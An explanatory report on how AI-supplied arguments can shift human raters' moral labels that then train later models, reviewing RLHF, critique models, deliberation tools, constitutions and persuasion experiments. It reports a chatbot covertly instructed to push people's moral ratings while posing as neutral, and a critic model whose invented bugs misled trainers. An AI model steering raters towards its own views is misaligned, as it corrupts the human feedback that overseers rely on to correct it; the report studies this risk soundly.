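# When AI-supplied arguments shape the moral labels that train AI

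## What are reflective labels, and how can an AI influence them?

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on human judgments. They pay people, called raters, to read what a model wrote and record which of two replies is better, whether a statement is true, or whether an action is acceptable. Each recorded judgment is a label. Labels matter most for questions whose answers no program can check, such as whether a kind lie is wrong.

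First reactions are doubtful training data because people often answer in a hurry and without the facts. Under several proposals, raters therefore judge only after considering evidence and arguments, which an AI model can supply cheaply, at any hour and on any subject. If the resulting labels then train that model or its successor, the model has influenced its own training or its successor's.

### From a judgment to a trained model

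The best-known way to train on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a model that can already follow requests. Next, they collect human preferences and use them to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which outputs people will approve of. Finally, the main model writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

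Raters usually compare two replies rather than grade one. The standard formula, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives it, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the reward model's score. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the raters' choices.

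After that, the reward model replaces the raters. It scores replies that no person has read, to questions that no rater saw, so a label affects more than the case it records. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the comparisons, but the labels serve the same purpose. Lambert also describes RLHF as now only one part of the training that follows a model's initial training on internet text. Another part rewards the model for answers that a computer can verify. Moral questions have no such check, so training on them still relies heavily on human labels.

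*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a system trained on 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments of everyday situations, most of them from educated white Americans. On situations kept out of training, Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time. That figure measures agreement with the crowdworkers, not whether they were right. Jiang and colleagues released the judgments without endorsing them, and they warn that a model built this way takes on the prejudices its raters share.

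### Raw ratings and reflective labels

One hard case that Jiang and colleagues mention is lying to protect a loved one's feelings, where the norm against lying conflicts with the norm against hurting people you love. A sharper version that makes a good test question is whether you may lie to a dying relative to spare them distress. Raters can mark their approval of the lie from 0 ("never acceptable") to 100 ("entirely acceptable").

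Suppose a rater reads the question, thinks for ten seconds and marks 40. That is a raw rating, a label the rater gives at once, without added evidence, argument or time to reflect. Now suppose the same rater first learns that the relative is an aunt who has asked directly how long she has to live, and that she has a daughter abroad she might want to call. But she also frightens easily, and the doctors expect her to die within a day or two. The number the rater marks after weighing all this is a reflective label. If an AI model supplied some of the considerations, it is an argument-assisted label.

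In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell (2019) compared the question "Do you prefer A or B?" with "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" They expected answers to the direct question to be less accurate, for four reasons. First, people have biases, and a direct question mostly prompts fast, heuristic thinking. Second, people lack knowledge. Deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice, for example, may require knowing both medicine and law. Third, some questions take more reasoning than a person can manage, especially in a short time. Fourth, the correct answer may depend on how a particular community does things.

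All four apply in the aunt's case. The rater may be reacting to a memory of their own father's death. They may not know how much a patient in that state can still take in, and they have perhaps a minute to decide. They may come from a family where relatives decide among themselves who is told what, or from one where that would be an outrage. The wording of the question also adds noise. OpenAI's announcement of the paper *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) points out that people's judgments of how wrong an action is can vary with whether the question includes the word "morally", so the phrasing may account for some of that first 40.

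Irving and Askell tie these reasons to a definition of alignment, the task of making AI systems reliably do what people want. Alignment could aim at the answer a person would give if they had all the knowledge in the world, unlimited time to think, and someone to help them avoid their biases by pointing them out. Irving and Askell call this reflective equilibrium.

The term comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, and philosophers use it more strictly. In the method described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person starts from considered judgments, which are those they make when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain from the result. They look for principles that would explain these judgments, and where the two clash they revise one or the other, taking account of the arguments and theories that bear on both.

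Suppose a rater disapproves of the deathbed lie and believes that lying is wrong because it denies people the chance to decide for themselves. This principle explains many of the rater's views on doctors and salesmen, but it gives little reason to object to lying to someone who has no decisions left to make. The rater therefore has to either soften the disapproval or change the principle, perhaps to the claim that people have a right to the truth about their own lives whether or not they can act on it. The rater then has to test the new principle against other cases. In the "wide" version of the method, which most of its defenders favour, the rater also has to test it against rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories from fields such as psychology.

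Irving and Askell have in mind an idealised answer to a question, while Rawls had in mind a fit among all of a person's beliefs that bear on it. No rater reaches either in 15 minutes, so a reflective label is better compared to something more modest. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) applies Rawls's method to the training of language models and separates spontaneous initial moral judgments from the considered ones that remain after filtering out those shaped by haste, duress or self-interest. A raw rating resembles an initial judgment, but a reflective label is, with luck, a considered one and therefore a decent place to begin looking for an equilibrium.

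Rawls accepted that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of their reflection may affect the principles they settle on. The encyclopedia also cites an experiment in which the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. If the course of reflection affects its outcome, then whoever picks the considerations and their order, whether a person or an AI, has some influence over the rater's conclusion. Irving and Askell expected disagreements to persist even at reflective equilibrium, and warned that the concept might break down when applied to real human judgment.

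### What a model can put in front of a rater

Forms of AI help differ in how much of the judging they leave to the rater. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) showed raters different parts of an AI assistant's output: search results, quotations from web pages, and the assistant's reasoning, judgment, and confidence. For moral questions, five kinds of help are worth distinguishing.

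Evidence is material that the rater can weigh without help, such as findings on how dying patients respond to bad news. A one-sided argument supports a single answer, for instance that the aunt's last day should be peaceful. In a two-sided debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the rater decides between them, so the debate's value depends on how good a judge the rater is. A verdict is the model's own answer, such as "70 out of 100", with or without reasons. In a dialogue, the rater asks the model questions and it replies.

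Oversight researchers call one version of the dialogue *consultancy*. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) defines it as a judge questioning a single model that argues for one of two options. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) finds the same structure in ordinary use, whenever a person talks with one model and then decides whether to accept its answer. Researchers often test these formats with training in mind. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) asks whether a weaker judge produces better reward labels with debate than with consultancy or with the answer alone.

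The most obvious way for an AI to steer a rater is to give a verdict, because the rater can copy the number. Evidence can steer raters less obviously, because somebody has to choose which findings to show. A model that retrieves five studies on patients' anxiety and none on their wish to say goodbye has made a kind of argument. Jain and colleagues could count the cases in which the assistant led raters into error, because each of their 1,918 test sentences came with a trusted label, "accurate" or "inaccurate". Moral questions, such as the one about the aunt, have no trusted label to check raters against.

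### The loop

Put the pieces together and a company that trains on argument-assisted labels runs through five steps.

1. A model supplies considerations about the deathbed lie.
2. A rater reads them and judges. Say the mark is now 55, where the raw rating was 40.
3. The company stores the 55 as the rater's label.
4. The company trains the next model on the stored labels, usually by way of a reward model.
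5. That next model supplies the considerations for the next batch of raters.

A fairly small change at the second step can reverse the effect of training at the fourth. Suppose 100 raters choose between a reply that condones the lie and one that advises gentle honesty. If 40 choose the condoning reply, the formula above fits best when that reply scores about 0.4 points below the other, and training steers the main model towards honesty. If the model's arguments raise the number to 55, the condoning reply scores about 0.2 points above the other, and training steers the model towards condoning the lie. The reward model will also apply the change to similar cases that no rater has considered, such as what to tell a frightened child before an operation.

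There is good evidence that people change their labels at the second step. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment with 410 annotators and more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. Annotators who saw a language model's suggestions shifted their labels towards the model's. The suggestions were verdicts rather than arguments, and the experiment did not train a new model, so it bears only on the second step.

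None of the five steps requires a model to try to influence anyone. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) argues that most systems trained and deployed with people will affect those people's preferences, whether or not the designers intend it. A model could influence the labels just by writing more fluently about comfort than about candour.

A changed rating is not a fault in itself, since the point of adding argument S is that it may change the answer. If the rater went from 40 to 55 after learning that the aunt had no decisions left to make, the label probably got better. If the rater moved because the model emphasized her fear and left out the daughter abroad, it probably got worse. The stored number is 55 either way, so nobody can check which happened unless the company also keeps the argument and the earlier 40.

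Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, held that background theories should have support independent of the moral judgments they are used to test. In the first round, the model's arguments may meet this standard fairly well, since they draw on a vast body of human writing. But after a few rounds, the arguments come from a model shaped partly by raters' earlier answers to the same kind of question, so some of what looks like a new reason may just reflect earlier labels.

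The process is not circular if a company keeps one frozen model to write the arguments, or uses the labels only to train an unrelated system, because the fifth step then does not happen. Raters' judgments may still shift, but those shifts no longer affect the arguments they hear.

This problem is easy to confuse with three others. When developers train a model on model-written text, the model's output returns to it without a person judging anything in between. In sycophancy, or flattery of users, the model moves towards what the person already thinks, whereas here the person moves towards the model's view. When an AI labels outputs alone, its judgment enters the training data openly as an AI's, rather than through a person's label.

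Jain and colleagues argue against leaving the labelling to AI because people are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human preferences. That is a strong argument for collecting raw ratings, but a weaker one for collecting argument-assisted labels. Such a label is still by definition the rater's preference, but the company can no longer treat it as independent evidence of what people think.

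## Which training methods already let a model supply the considerations?

Researchers and companies have built each of the five steps, but rarely all five in one project. The projects differ in where the considerations come from, what the raters judge, and whether anyone trains a model on their answers.

### Stories about becoming wiser

Moral Graph Elicitation shows a model's moral arguments to ordinary people. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) designed it in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* to collect values specific enough to steer a language model. They recruited 500 Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old behave when he refuses to do his homework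 and spends all his time at his computer, or a user asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what an AI should consider when it answers. Many people reply to such questions with slogans, so the chatbot asked what they had paid attention to in similar choices they had made, or what someone they admire would pay attention to. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. About 97% of participants ended up with a card, including people who had started with a slogan like "Abortion is murder".

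So far the model had mostly drawn out what people already thought, but in the next stage it supplied arguments. GPT-4 looked for pairs of cards where one might improve on the other, and wrote a story about a fictional person who moved from one to the other. Participants read three of these stories and said whether the person had become wiser. Where a majority agreed, the researchers recorded a link between the two cards, which produced a "moral graph" of 85 values and 100 links.

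For the dying aunt, one card might tell an adviser to look for ways to spare her fear, and another to look for things she would still want to say or hear. The story might be about a nephew who followed the first card until he realised he had wanted her calm mainly so they could say goodbye properly.

GPT-4's stories argue for only one side, because its instructions aimed at making each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the method open to model bias, and they left it to later work to find out how far a convincing story can sway people. This makes their most striking result hard to interpret. Participants overwhelmingly agreed about which moves were gains, even on abortion, and the finished graph contained only one small cycle (a loop in which each value counts as wiser than the last). People may share more moral ground than their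 slogans suggest, or GPT-4's stories may have persuaded them. Having another group judge the same pairs of cards without a story would help to distinguish these explanations. Most participants felt well represented (89.1%) and thought their own value had ended up in a fair position (89%), but people whom a story had persuaded would probably say the same.

The researchers' ranking method could also spread a story's effect. They use PageRank, an algorithm invented to rank web pages by the links between them. If one participant judges value A wiser than B, and another judges D wiser than A, then D also gains from the first vote. In the study, this helped "Informed Autonomy", the value that women with experience of the decision most often put forward. It rose to the top under PageRank as more people took part, but slipped slightly under a simple vote count. But if a misleading story led participants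 to judge D wiser than A, D would also gain from the votes for A.

Klingefjord and colleagues did not train a model on the graph in this study. They suggest that annotators could rate replies by how well they follow the winning value, or that a reward model could learn directly from the order of the values. They also hope that a superintelligent AI could one day add its own values and links for people to check. Their evidence that people could do this checking is that participants managed to assess the stories, but a persuasive story might undermine that ability. OpenAI funded the first run, according to the announcement *OpenAI x DFT*, and its model wrote the stories.

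### Critiques written for raters

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of answers so that people could judge the answers better. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to code with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes lines from a program and comments on what is wrong with them.

The researchers trained the critic model by RLHF. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then compared several critiques of the result. They had access to a critic model while they worked, and the researchers asked them to check that it missed each new bug at least once in three tries. The researchers replaced that critic with a newer version twice during the collection. The critic's output therefore influenced the data that trained its successors, although here the influence was useful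 because it led the contractors to insert bugs that the critic sometimes missed.

The researchers also tested the critic as an aid for contractors reviewing code, who started with its comments already filled in. The contractors often deleted some of these comments but less often added their own, so the critic largely determined what the review covered. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that other trainers preferred these assisted critiques to unassisted ones more than 60% of the time, and that the company was starting to build such models into its RLHF labelling. It also reported that trainers sometimes mislabelled code after reading about a bug that the critic had made up.

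Critiques of code are easier to check than critiques of moral answers, because a contractor who has just inserted a bug can see at once whether a critique found it. McAleese and colleagues chose this procedure partly because contractors may struggle to verify an obscure claim or notice what a critique leaves out. On code without an inserted bug, the contractors agreed with one another less and the resulting critics were worse. Somebody could insert a false fact or an insult into a reply about the aunt, but not a moral mistake that every rater would recognise, because raters disagree about what counts as one. The method can still be used outside code. CriticGPT found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless, and most of those tasks did not involve code.

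OpenAI has since asked people directly about replies to value-laden questions. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries and gave each up to 20 prompts, such as whether universal basic income would help the US economy. Participants ranked four model-written replies to each prompt. They then rated six ready-made criteria that a reply might meet, from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own.

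Criteria like these act partly as arguments, because a person who has to rate one about work incentives has to think about work incentives. People ranked the replies to a prompt before they saw its criteria, which protects the ranking to some extent. But the criteria for the third prompt could easily influence the ranking for the tenth. Hitzig and colleagues also used a mix of language models and human review to rewrite and merge the criteria for the shorter version of the dataset, usually down to four for each prompt.

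They use the finished criteria to score replies, and present the scores as a way to measure how far a model's behaviour is from what people want. In a follow-up study, people preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Training on the scores would take little extra work, because any score that ranks replies can serve as a reward.

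### Group statements that learn from ratings

In *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues at DeepMind ran all five steps on moral and political questions, although the considerations came mostly from the participants. They put people in the UK into small groups and asked each person to write an opinion on a question such as "should we raise taxes on the rich?" A language model read the opinions and drafted statements that the group might agree on. The participants then rated each statement's quality and how much they agreed with it, on seven-point scales.

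The researchers trained the drafting model on the statements with high quality ratings. They used the agreement ratings to train a reward model that predicts, from a person's written opinion, how far that person would agree with a given statement. Then they repeated the process with new participants, using the retrained model to write the drafts and the reward model to pick which ones people would see. They ran this cycle twice, and 1,524 people contributed to the training data.

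Picking a draft for a group requires combining each member's predicted agreement into one score. Suppose the reward model predicts agreement of 7, 7 and 1 for one statement, and 5, 5 and 4 for another. The first has the higher average (5 against about 4.7), but the second is much better for the least satisfied member. Whoever chooses the rule for combining predictions therefore has some say in what people read. However, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference between the rules in people's average or lowest agreement.

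The model was probably mostly following its participants' opinions. When Bakker and colleagues secretly left out a few participants' opinions, those participants were more likely to dissent from the statement. If the model had been writing its own views into the drafts, leaving people out should have mattered less.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this into the Habermas Machine. It adds a round in which members criticise the leading statement and the model revises it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes a system card, a short description of what the tool does. According to the system card, the tool "does not inform participants" and other systems would have to do that.

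The ratings also record something weaker than a moral judgment. The Habermas Machine looks for common ground, which *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) describes as propositions that people accept for the sake of the conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. A rater who wants the voting age changed can still endorse the statement "we feel that the voting age should stay at 18, though some of us disagree."

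Yet people's own positions moved as well. Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement as the gap between the percentages on each side of an issue, and that gap grew by about eight points. In one set of groups, the share that reached unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change in a comparison group, where people only read and rated each other's opinions. The increase in agreement could be due to mediation in general, because views seem to have converged similarly in the rounds where a human mediator's statement won.

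In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, separate groups often moved in the same direction. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, and support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. The same AI model mediated every group, so bias in the model is an obvious possible explanation. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that received more statements leaning towards "agree" also moved further towards "agree", and found no significant relationship (a coefficient of 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07). That counts somewhat against bias. But the estimate is positive, the test could have missed a modest effect, and it measured only which side a statement took, not which reasons it gave.

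### Claude's constitution

Anthropic can train its model, Claude, on Claude's own output without a rater in between. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company wants Claude to have, and the document's crucial role in training. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude uses the document to produce many kinds of training data, including conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, replies that fit its values, and rankings of possible replies. Anthropic can use all of these to train future versions.

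For instance, Claude might write a conversation in which a nephew asks whether to lie to his aunt, draft several replies, and rank them by how well they fit the constitution. The ranking could then train the next Claude, which would write and rank the next set. This process has every part of the loop except the person who reads the considerations and judges.

This approach grew out of Constitutional AI, an earlier Anthropic method that rewards a model for following written principles. Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, quotes the researchers who introduced the method as having "moved further away from reliance on human supervision". Abiri objects that a private company chooses the principles without the public. Leaving out raters makes Claude's influence visible, but it also means that no rater's reactions can correct Claude's rankings.

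Human judgment enters mainly through the document, which lists "several Claude models" among its authors. If a human author changed a passage after reading a Claude model's comments, then a model influenced a human judgment that will be used to train its successors. This influence would at least be easier to trace than a shift spread over thousands of ratings, because anyone can read the document.

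### Raters with a chatbot in another tab

A company may also collect argument-assisted labels without knowing it. Raters paid by the task have a reason to paste a question into a chatbot, and the company would then record the answer as a raw rating.

The best figures on AI use come from people who take surveys, not from raters who train AI, though both kinds of work attract people who do paid tasks online. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports a survey about drones and privacy run in July and August 2025. Xu and Malkin flagged participants who copied the questions and pasted long passages from elsewhere, who pasted text at least once for every open question, or who admitted to using AI. They flagged four of 50 participants (8%) on Prolific, a recruitment site popular with academics, and 83.7% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. About two-fifths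 of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together.

These are suspected cases, but earlier estimates also suggest widespread use. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on one platform said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) compares seven survey studies and reports a significantly higher share of AI-generated answers in those run after 2022.

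Asking people afterwards whether they used AI doesn't help much. Every Prolific participant denied it, including the four whom Xu and Malkin had flagged. Asking people beforehand not to use AI may help more, since the researchers flagged nobody in a group of 50 who got that request. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers tried blocking copy and paste, but they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a chatbot. Many others gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies.

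The effect of chatbot use on moral labels depends on which part of the task people hand over. Suspected chatbot users got a simple comprehension question right only 67.4% of the time, against 90.9% for everyone else, even though chatbots answer it easily. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people had a chatbot write their open answers, then clicked carelessly through the multiple-choice questions. If raters do the same, their written reasons would come from a model, while their 0 to 100 ratings would be mostly noise. But if a rater reads the chatbot's answer before choosing a number, the number may reflect the chatbot's view.

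Labels shaped by a chatbot's arguments feed back into its maker's models only if the maker collects those labels or trains on similar data. This is quite possible with a popular chatbot. One participant pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", which comes from a button in ChatGPT's interface, and deleted those words before submitting.

### What no developer has documented

| Method | Model supplies considerations | People judge after seeing them | Labels train a model | That model supplies the next considerations |
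|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Graph Elicitation | Yes, as stories | Yes | Proposed | Hoped for |
| CriticGPT | Yes, about code | Yes | Yes, the critic | Yes |
| CoVal | Ready-made criteria | Yes | No, they score replies | No |
| Habermas Machine and its forerunner | Mostly participants' own | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Claude's constitution | Yes | No, Claude ranks replies | Yes | Yes |
| Undisclosed chatbot use | Yes | Sometimes | If the task is AI training | Only if it is the company's chatbot |

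No developer has published an account of training a model on moral labels that raters gave after reading that model's own arguments. The 2022 DeepMind study comes closest, but its model worked from reasons that participants had supplied, and its labels recorded agreement with a group's statement. For moral questions, nobody has shown that a successor model adopts a view because its predecessor persuaded raters of it, or that the successor would then argue for that view more strongly.

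The lack of a published account is only weak evidence about what companies do in private. Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI preference data behind the latest models is unknown, and companies rarely describe what they show their raters. In 2024, OpenAI announced that it would give its trainers AI critiques when they label data for RLHF, the same kind of training that teaches ChatGPT how to answer requests for advice. If a critic ever comments on a reply about the dying aunt, the rating that follows is an argument-assisted moral label, even if the company doesn't call it one.

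## How far do AI suggestions and arguments move people's judgments?

A company that shows its raters an AI's comments needs to know how far the comments move the ratings. One measure is uptake, the fraction of the distance towards the AI's suggestion that a rater's judgment moves. If a rater would have given the lie to the dying aunt a 40, the AI suggests 70 and the rater gives it 55, uptake is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40), or one half. To calculate uptake, researchers need the person's answers before and after the AI's help, and a suggestion that can be expressed as a number. Few experiments record all of this, so most published figures are rougher.

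The experiments also involve different tasks. In labelling experiments, people sort material using somebody else's definitions, as raters often do at work. In persuasion experiments, people give their own opinion and the AI argues for one side. Nearly all the evidence on moral questions comes from persuasion experiments, because the best labelling evidence is about other subjects.

### Tags that follow the suggestion

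*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* reports a labelling experiment that Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara ran with 410 annotators. They used 400 excerpts from recorded community conversations. Half came from small groups in New York in 2022, where people discussed COVID-19 and their own vaccine decisions, and half came from conversations in Boston in 2021 about problems in marginalised communities. Annotators marked which themes came up in each excerpt, using a separate list for each city. Community workers wrote the New York list, which had 20 themes, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism" and "Not wanting to get the virus". Five people tagged each excerpt, and a tag counted when at least three chose it.

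Some annotators worked without help. Others saw GPT-4's tags for the excerpt, either in a line of text (with or without a note that they came from AI) or as options already highlighted. On the New York excerpts, the majority chose 40% of GPT-4's tags without help and 81% to 87% with help, depending on the display. The share that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and it was highest when the tags were already highlighted.

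Majority voting probably makes this shift look bigger than it was for individual annotators. Suppose five people decide independently, and each has a 45% chance of choosing a tag. At least three of them will choose it about 41% of the time. If each person's chance rises to 70%, the majority will choose it about 84% of the time. A 25-point change in individual choices becomes a 43-point change in the majority labels. Real annotators and excerpts vary more than this, but any company that keeps only majority labels will store the larger shift.

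The assisted labels also changed how well GPT-4 seemed to do the task. Researchers often score models on such tasks with F1, which combines precision, the fraction of the model's tags that also appear in the reference labels, and recall, the fraction of the reference tags that the model found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model applies a tag to 10 excerpts, 6 of them correctly, and misses 6 others that should have it, its precision is 0.6, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.55, where 1 is a perfect score. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when measured against the unassisted majority and 0.79 when measured against people who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's tags were the same both times, and only the labels used to score them changed. The F1 of Llama, an open model the researchers also tried, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. A company that tested its model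 on labels like these could easily think the model was much better than it was.

The labels can also mislead anyone studying the people in the conversations. In the unassisted labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the rarest personal motive for vaccination, assigned to 4 of 200 excerpts. After annotators had seen GPT-4's suggestions, it was assigned to 19.

The annotators may have been right to follow GPT-4. People who have 20 themes to keep in mind will forget some, and a suggestion can remind them. The unassisted annotators also often disagreed with one another, so their majority is an unreliable standard. But GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (an F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unassisted majority. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that a model may define a theme differently from the annotators. If so, the annotators who followed GPT-4 were partly adopting its definitions.

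Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they were no faster. Annotators took 66 to 79 seconds per New York excerpt with GPT-4's help and 54 without it, although the assisted groups also answered an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The assisted groups failed simple comprehension checks about as often as those without suggestions, so their confidence is weak evidence that their labels had improved.

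The experiment has limits as a guide to moral labels. Each annotator worked in only one condition, so nobody can calculate how much the suggestions influenced any one person, or say how that person would have tagged excerpts a week later without help. Experts, or people from the communities in the recordings, might have rejected more suggestions than the crowdworkers did. A person can also accept the tag "Mistrust or Skepticism" without giving up a conviction, but accepting a judgment that a lie is wrong may require giving one up.

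### Moral ratings after five minutes of chat

People's moral views do seem to move, at least for a few minutes. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 young adults at the University of Hong Kong read eight short scenes and rated how immoral each act was, from 1 (not at all) to 9 (extremely). In one scene, a teacher hits a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class, and in another, a manager promotes a relative who does poor work. The researchers chose scenes that an earlier group had rated near the middle of the scale with only moderate confidence, so that ratings could move either way.

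After each rating, participants talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and then rated the scene again. They discussed the scene for four of the eight scenes and a harmless topic, such as whether they preferred dogs or cats, for the other four. Two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight scenes again.

The chatbot had instructions to present itself as a neutral coach, shift the rating, and never reveal which way it was pushing. If the first rating was above 5, it brought up mitigating considerations, such as the pressure the person was under. If the rating was below 5, it emphasised considerations such as foreseeable harm. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. It used questions and comparisons and did not ask for a different number, so this experiment is unusually close to argument-assisted labelling.

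Among participants with ratings above 5, the average of those ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 after the chat. Among the 26 who also had ratings below 5, the average of those rose from 3.2 to 4.4. Two weeks later, the averages were 6.8 and 4.7. Ratings of scenes that participants had not discussed stayed almost flat at about 5.5. Teng and colleagues conclude that the chatbot changed moral judgments and that the changes lasted and even grew.

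Regression to the mean could also explain the change. A person's ratings vary from one occasion to the next, even when their view stays the same. Suppose somebody's settled view of the teacher is about a 6, but the number they mark ranges from 4 to 8 with their mood and attention. If they mark 8 the first time, their next mark will probably be lower, whether or not anyone has talked to them. The chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so regression would look the same as persuasion.

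The flat average for the undiscussed scenes is inconclusive because high ratings tend to fall and low ratings tend to rise, and the two can cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore split the undiscussed ratings at 5 as well. Immediately after the chat, ratings had moved in the discussed scenes but not in the matching undiscussed ones. This held for both the lenient and strict directions, so the immediate effect looks real. However, the test for the lenient direction only just passed the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.045), and the test for the strict direction involved few people.

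Their check on the two-week result is weaker. It compares the ratings just after the chat with the ratings two weeks later. Over those two weeks, high ratings of undiscussed scenes fell significantly, as regression to the mean predicts, while the ratings that the chatbot had already lowered held steady. Teng and colleagues read this steadiness as lasting persuasion, but the undiscussed scenes were catching up, so the chatbot may have done little more than bring forward a fall that was coming anyway. Comparing the change from the first rating to the last in both sets of scenes, split at 5, would test this, but they don't report that comparison. For low ratings, the test they did run found no significant difference (p = 0.12). The ratings at two weeks also didn't differ significantly from those just after the chat, so the claim that the effect grew is doubtful too.

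Choosing the direction of each push at random would have avoided most of these problems, because regression to the mean would then have worked against the chatbot as often as for it. A better comparison would also help. Comparing with small talk about pets can't show how five minutes of thinking about the teacher would have changed people's judgments, and people who discuss a case with a truly neutral partner may also drift towards the middle.

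The effect was also narrow. Participants' ratings of how much punishment each person deserved shifted modestly after the chat on the researchers' overall measure, and no shift remained at the two-week follow-up. Teng and colleagues point out that they had told the chatbot to target immorality, not punishment. Some participants may also have learned to use the immorality scale differently without changing their minds about what should happen to the teacher.

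### Do the reasons do the work?

Reflective labels are worth collecting only if raters respond to reasons. If a rater changes a rating from 40 to 55 only because an AI recommended it, the label partly copies the AI's verdict, even if the screen also showed good reasons for the change.

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this with a dilemma in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless you push a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. Participants read an answer ChatGPT had given in December 2022 that recommended either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Half saw the whole answer, including its argument, and half saw only the recommendation. The researchers told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. They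 analysed responses from 1,269 people, all of whom correctly recalled the advice and its stated source.

The share who then judged it right to push the stranger was as follows.

| Named source | Advice | With argument | Without argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Push | 70% | 77% |
| ChatGPT | Don't push | 27% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Push | 75% | 78% |
| Moral advisor | Don't push | 18% | 19% |

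The argument made no statistically significant difference in any row, although people rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without one (3.29). Krügel and colleagues think that people readily take advice because it gets them out of a painful choice, then find it convincing because they followed it. *Justification optional*, the version of the study published in 2026, puts this more cautiously, as something advice "might" do.

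The experiment had no group without advice, so it measures the gap between the judgments of people given opposite recommendations, not how far either recommendation moved people from their own view. Most people reject pushing the stranger when researchers ask them without advice, so the advice to push probably accounts for most of the gap. The experiment also covered only one judgment about one bizarre case, and Krügel and colleagues note that ChatGPT has since stopped taking sides on it.

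In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) used choices that people might ask a chatbot about. In one, you have promised to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then find that you could get $300 online. UK participants marked what you should do on a 100-point slider from the selfish option to the altruistic one. GPT-4o wrote the advice, which was four sentences arguing for one side.

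In the first experiment, with 189 people, those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Attributing the advice to ChatGPT rather than to a philosopher with a PhD made no detectable difference to people's answers, although they rated the philosopher as more reliable.

The next experiment, with 490 people, collected answers both before and after the advice. Participants first tried out an assistant called AdviceAI, which gave either sensible or ridiculous answers. For example, the ridiculous version recommended daily interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant for dealing with lazy teammates. Participants rated that version far lower but followed its moral advice just as readily. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that selfish advice moved people about 18 points whichever version they had used, and altruistic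 advice roughly 6 to 11 points.

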